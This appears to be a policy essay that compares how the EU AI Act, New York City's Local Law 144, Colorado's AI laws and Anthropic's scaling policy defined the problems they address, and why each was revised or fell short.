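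When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its drafters assumed that the danger of an AI system depends on how it is used. They sorted uses into four tiers. They banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and required "high-risk" systems, for instance in healthcare, to pass an assessment before sale. Chatbots only had to tell people they were talking to a machine, and most other systems faced hardly any new duties. The EU already regulated toys and machinery through assessment before sale. This suggests that a familiar solution shaped how the drafters defined the problem, although they might also have chosen it on its merits.

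General-purpose models did not fit the EU AI Act's risk tiers, because the same model can write a poem, sort job applications and advise a patient. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while negotiators were still working on the Act, and they added separate rules for such models before it came into force in August 2024.

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products that already had their own safety rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

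A poor problem definition explains fairly well why legislators added general-purpose models to the Act late, but it does not explain the postponement. Legislators postponed the part of the Act that was most specific about the harm, when the rules they had added late for general-purpose models were already in force. Unfinished technical standards explain the postponement better, because companies were supposed to show that they complied by following those standards. Lobbying and fear of falling behind the United States and China may also have contributed.

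The same amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people. The original list of bans did not cover this harm, and legislators added the ban within two years of the Act coming into force, which is evidence that the law can adapt.

### Whether the Act structures its problem

*Pinning Down an Octopus* (Tomić and Štimac, 2025) is the most direct application of problem structuring to an AI law. It argues that the Act's definition of an AI system does not structure the problem. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A regulator can use it to determine which systems fall under its authority, but not what might go wrong with them or where to look.

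Tomić and Štimac also object that a system's risk tier determines both whether the Act really regulates it and how strictly. Biased data in an ordinary consumer app may escape attention because the app is in a low tier. In their view, the late addition of general-purpose models shows how this double role complicates regulation.

One paper proposes defining AI by features that do not change, as one might define an octopus by its three hearts instead of its colour, which changes. It divides every AI system into a decision model, data and an interface, and lists three issues under each. For example, a program that reads X-rays estimates the chance of a disease and alerts a doctor if that chance exceeds a set threshold. A regulator should examine both the estimate and the threshold. The paper found that the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check training data for bias, but includes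 little on bias that arises in the finished model.

This breakdown would give an inspector a useful checklist. It is more like Simon's architect dividing a house into smaller tasks than a workshop where rival parties compare their views. Tomić and Štimac say they drew on problem structuring methods, including Checkland's, but they built the framework from their own experience, five interviews and more than twenty policy papers and reports. Nobody has tested whether regulators who use the framework do better.

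Dividing a technology into parts does not settle which harms matter, so their nine issues also reflect a boundary judgement. The issues include bias, privacy, accessibility and the protection of children, but not terrorists using a model to plan an attack or developers losing control of one. The list covers much of the civil-rights lawyer's problem but little of the security adviser's or the computer scientist's.

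Tomić and Štimac may also expect too much of a definition. Article 3 defines an AI system because courts need to know what the Act covers. The lists of banned and high-risk uses show more clearly what the drafters think is wrong. Tomić and Štimac suggest that the definition is broad because the EU works by consensus, and governments with different interests can agree more easily on something abstract. A more precise definition might have been better for inspectors but harder to pass.

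### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021 and applied since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose between job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor to check it every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. American regulators conventionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not forbid any ratio.

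The drafters assumed that bias persists because applicants cannot see it. If employers had to publish their results, applicants could avoid the worst tools and employers would have a reason to buy fairer ones. Partly because the city can regulate local employers but not software companies based elsewhere, it put the duty on employers, who usually rent the tools and cannot inspect how they work.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in the first months, in the autumn of 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other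 conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this description, so two of them could use the same software and reach different answers. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* adds that the original proposal would have covered most hiring tools.

An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell students, and the researchers could not see notices sent only to applicants, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) still found few audits when they looked for every public one up to early November 2024. They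 found 44 reports, with audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the *Null Compliance* sample were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market would fail this standard. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may be rational, because breaking Local Law 144 costs at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while publishing evidence of discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit.

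Weak enforcement is the main rival explanation, and a state audit found evidence for it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the audit, which the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible agency. The agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the agency agreed to most of the audit's recommendations.

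Better staff training would not fix the problem with the law's scope. Enforcement depends on complaints, and an applicant who does not know that a tool has scored her cannot complain about it. If the agency improves enough to answer every call and check every report properly, but published audits are still rare after two years, the definition is probably more to blame than the enforcement.

The law also led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported. Its drafters may not have wanted this. The effect on applicants depends on whether the recruiters who replaced the software were less biased than it was, and no law requires employers to publish that information.

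### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado replaced its AI law before anybody had to obey it. The 2024 act required developers of "high-risk" systems, and the organisations that deploy them, to take care to prevent discrimination. Its 2026 replacement defines the problem differently:

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **What is wrong** | Automated systems discriminate | People do not know that a system influenced a decision about them, and cannot challenge it |
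| **Main duties** | Prevent discrimination, manage risks and assess impacts | Give notice, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, correct false data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable |
| **What would count as improvement** | Fewer discriminatory decisions | More people who can understand and contest decisions |

The change would partly address the civil-rights lawyer's complaint that people could not appeal. But the replacement is better suited to correcting individual mistakes than to detecting patterns. A woman whom a tool rejects for a job cannot tell from her own case whether it rejects women more often than men. She can still sue under ordinary discrimination law on the facts of her case, but a claim that the tool disadvantages women as a group usually needs a statistical comparison of many decisions, which the impact assessments in the 2024 act might have provided.

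The legislature knowingly fixed the form of its solution early. When Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act, he criticised its "complex compliance regime" and asked for changes before it took effect. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators failed to agree on any in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session agreed only to move the starting date from February to June 2026. According to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a task force convened by the governor then worked on a new framework for six months, and the replacement bill contained many of its recommendations. Legislators agreed on this bill much more easily. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced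 it on 1 May 2026, the House passed it by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

The task force may have succeeded where the legislature had failed because its members reexamined the problem. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) also points to strong industry opposition and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) mentions federal scrutiny. xAI sued in April 2026, nearly two years after Polis first asked for changes, so the lawsuit cannot have started the revision, though it may have sped it up. The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from that of learning, because a company that explains why a duty is impractical is both informing legislators and defending its own interests.

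*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirmed on 20 November that the new duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027, but they may not be enforced at first. When xAI sued, the attorney general agreed not to enforce the 2024 act or its replacement until two weeks after the court rules on the company's request to block the law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended.

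In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked the attorney general to give businesses at least a year after the final rules before the duties apply. It was not satisfied with his statement that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". On the same day, consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules.

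### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies also write rules for themselves. Anthropic promised in its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause training more capable models if it could not put suitable safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics who called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" that November cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

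The 2023 policy treated the problem as one company's models advancing faster than its safeguards. The company can solve that problem by stopping, but if the problem is a race between several companies, one company's pause may only change who builds the dangerous model. The policy also fixed the form of the solution before its content, because Anthropic promised to pause when it had not yet defined the safeguards for its most capable future models.

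Competition could explain the change even if understanding of the problem stayed the same. A promise to pause is easy for a company to stand by while the conditions for it are remote, and much harder once rivals are close behind and investors expect growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a third definition of the problem, under which a pause can add to the danger by giving those states time to get ahead.

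The promises the company is still willing to make could help outsiders judge its motives. If it believes the race is the problem, it has reason to commit to pausing whenever its main rivals pause under inspection. A company that mainly wanted freedom to continue would probably avoid even that conditional promise. In either case, governments should not rely heavily on a safeguard that a company can withdraw on its own.

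### When revision is a good sign

Lindblom would expect legislators to revise a law as they learn, so a revision doesn't prove that the first version was a mistake. In a fast-moving field, a law that never changed would be more worrying. What the revisers had learned matters more. The EU's negotiators added general-purpose models after a new kind of product had reached the public, so they were responding to evidence about the technology. Colorado's amendments and the Digital Omnibus changed duties that had not yet applied to anyone, so the revisers could know what companies expected compliance to cost, but not how much harm the duties would have prevented.

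Local Law 144 is the only one of the three laws with several years of evidence about rules of this kind, and the agency has responded by changing how it enforces the law. That may be the right place to start, but better enforcement alone will not show whether audit reports are useful to job applicants.

These cases cannot show how often a poor problem definition causes an AI rule to fail, because they are well known partly for having run into trouble, and a law that worked would attract fewer studies. In all four, at least one other explanation fits some of the facts as well as a poor definition does.

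### The EU case replayed

Could participants in a structuring workshop have raised general-purpose models before the Commission published its proposal in April 2021? Nobody can rerun the drafting of the Act, so the answer below is a judgement made with hindsight.

The most promising step is to list and rate assumptions, as in strategic assumption surfacing and testing. The four tiers depend on the assumption that whoever sells an AI system knows what customers will use it for. Officials used to medical devices might have rated this as very important and nearly certain. But companies had been building products on GPT-3 since 2020, some for purposes OpenAI had not planned. A participant from one of these companies could have rated the assumption as very doubtful, which would have put it at the centre of the debate. The Commission would have had to invite such a participant, because ministries,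 hospitals and machinery manufacturers would probably all have shared the assumption.

Other developments were harder or impossible to anticipate in 2021:

| Later development | What a workshop in early 2021 could have done |
|---|---|
| One model serves many uses and fits no tier | Raised it, because such models already existed |
| Technical standards arrive late | Planned for a delay, without knowing how long it would be |
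| ChatGPT reaches a mass public within months of its release in November 2022 | Nothing specific |
| Legislators postpone the high-risk duties six days before the first ones begin | Nothing specific |

Raising the subject early would not have guaranteed a good rule. If the drafters had put a compute threshold of 10²⁴ operations in the 2021 proposal, it would soon have covered many models that nobody considered dangerous. That threshold is about three times what GPT-3 had needed and a tenth of the figure the EU later chose. The workshop would have done more good by recommending that the Commission have the power to write rules for models without a fixed purpose once it knew more about them.

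The benefit might also have been modest. Negotiators added general-purpose models before the Act became law, so a workshop might not have changed the Act's final scope. It could have given officials about two more years to prepare and a reason to design the tiers and the rules for general-purpose models together. It would have taken little effort compared with three years of negotiation, but the Commission would have had to hold it before settling on the tiers.
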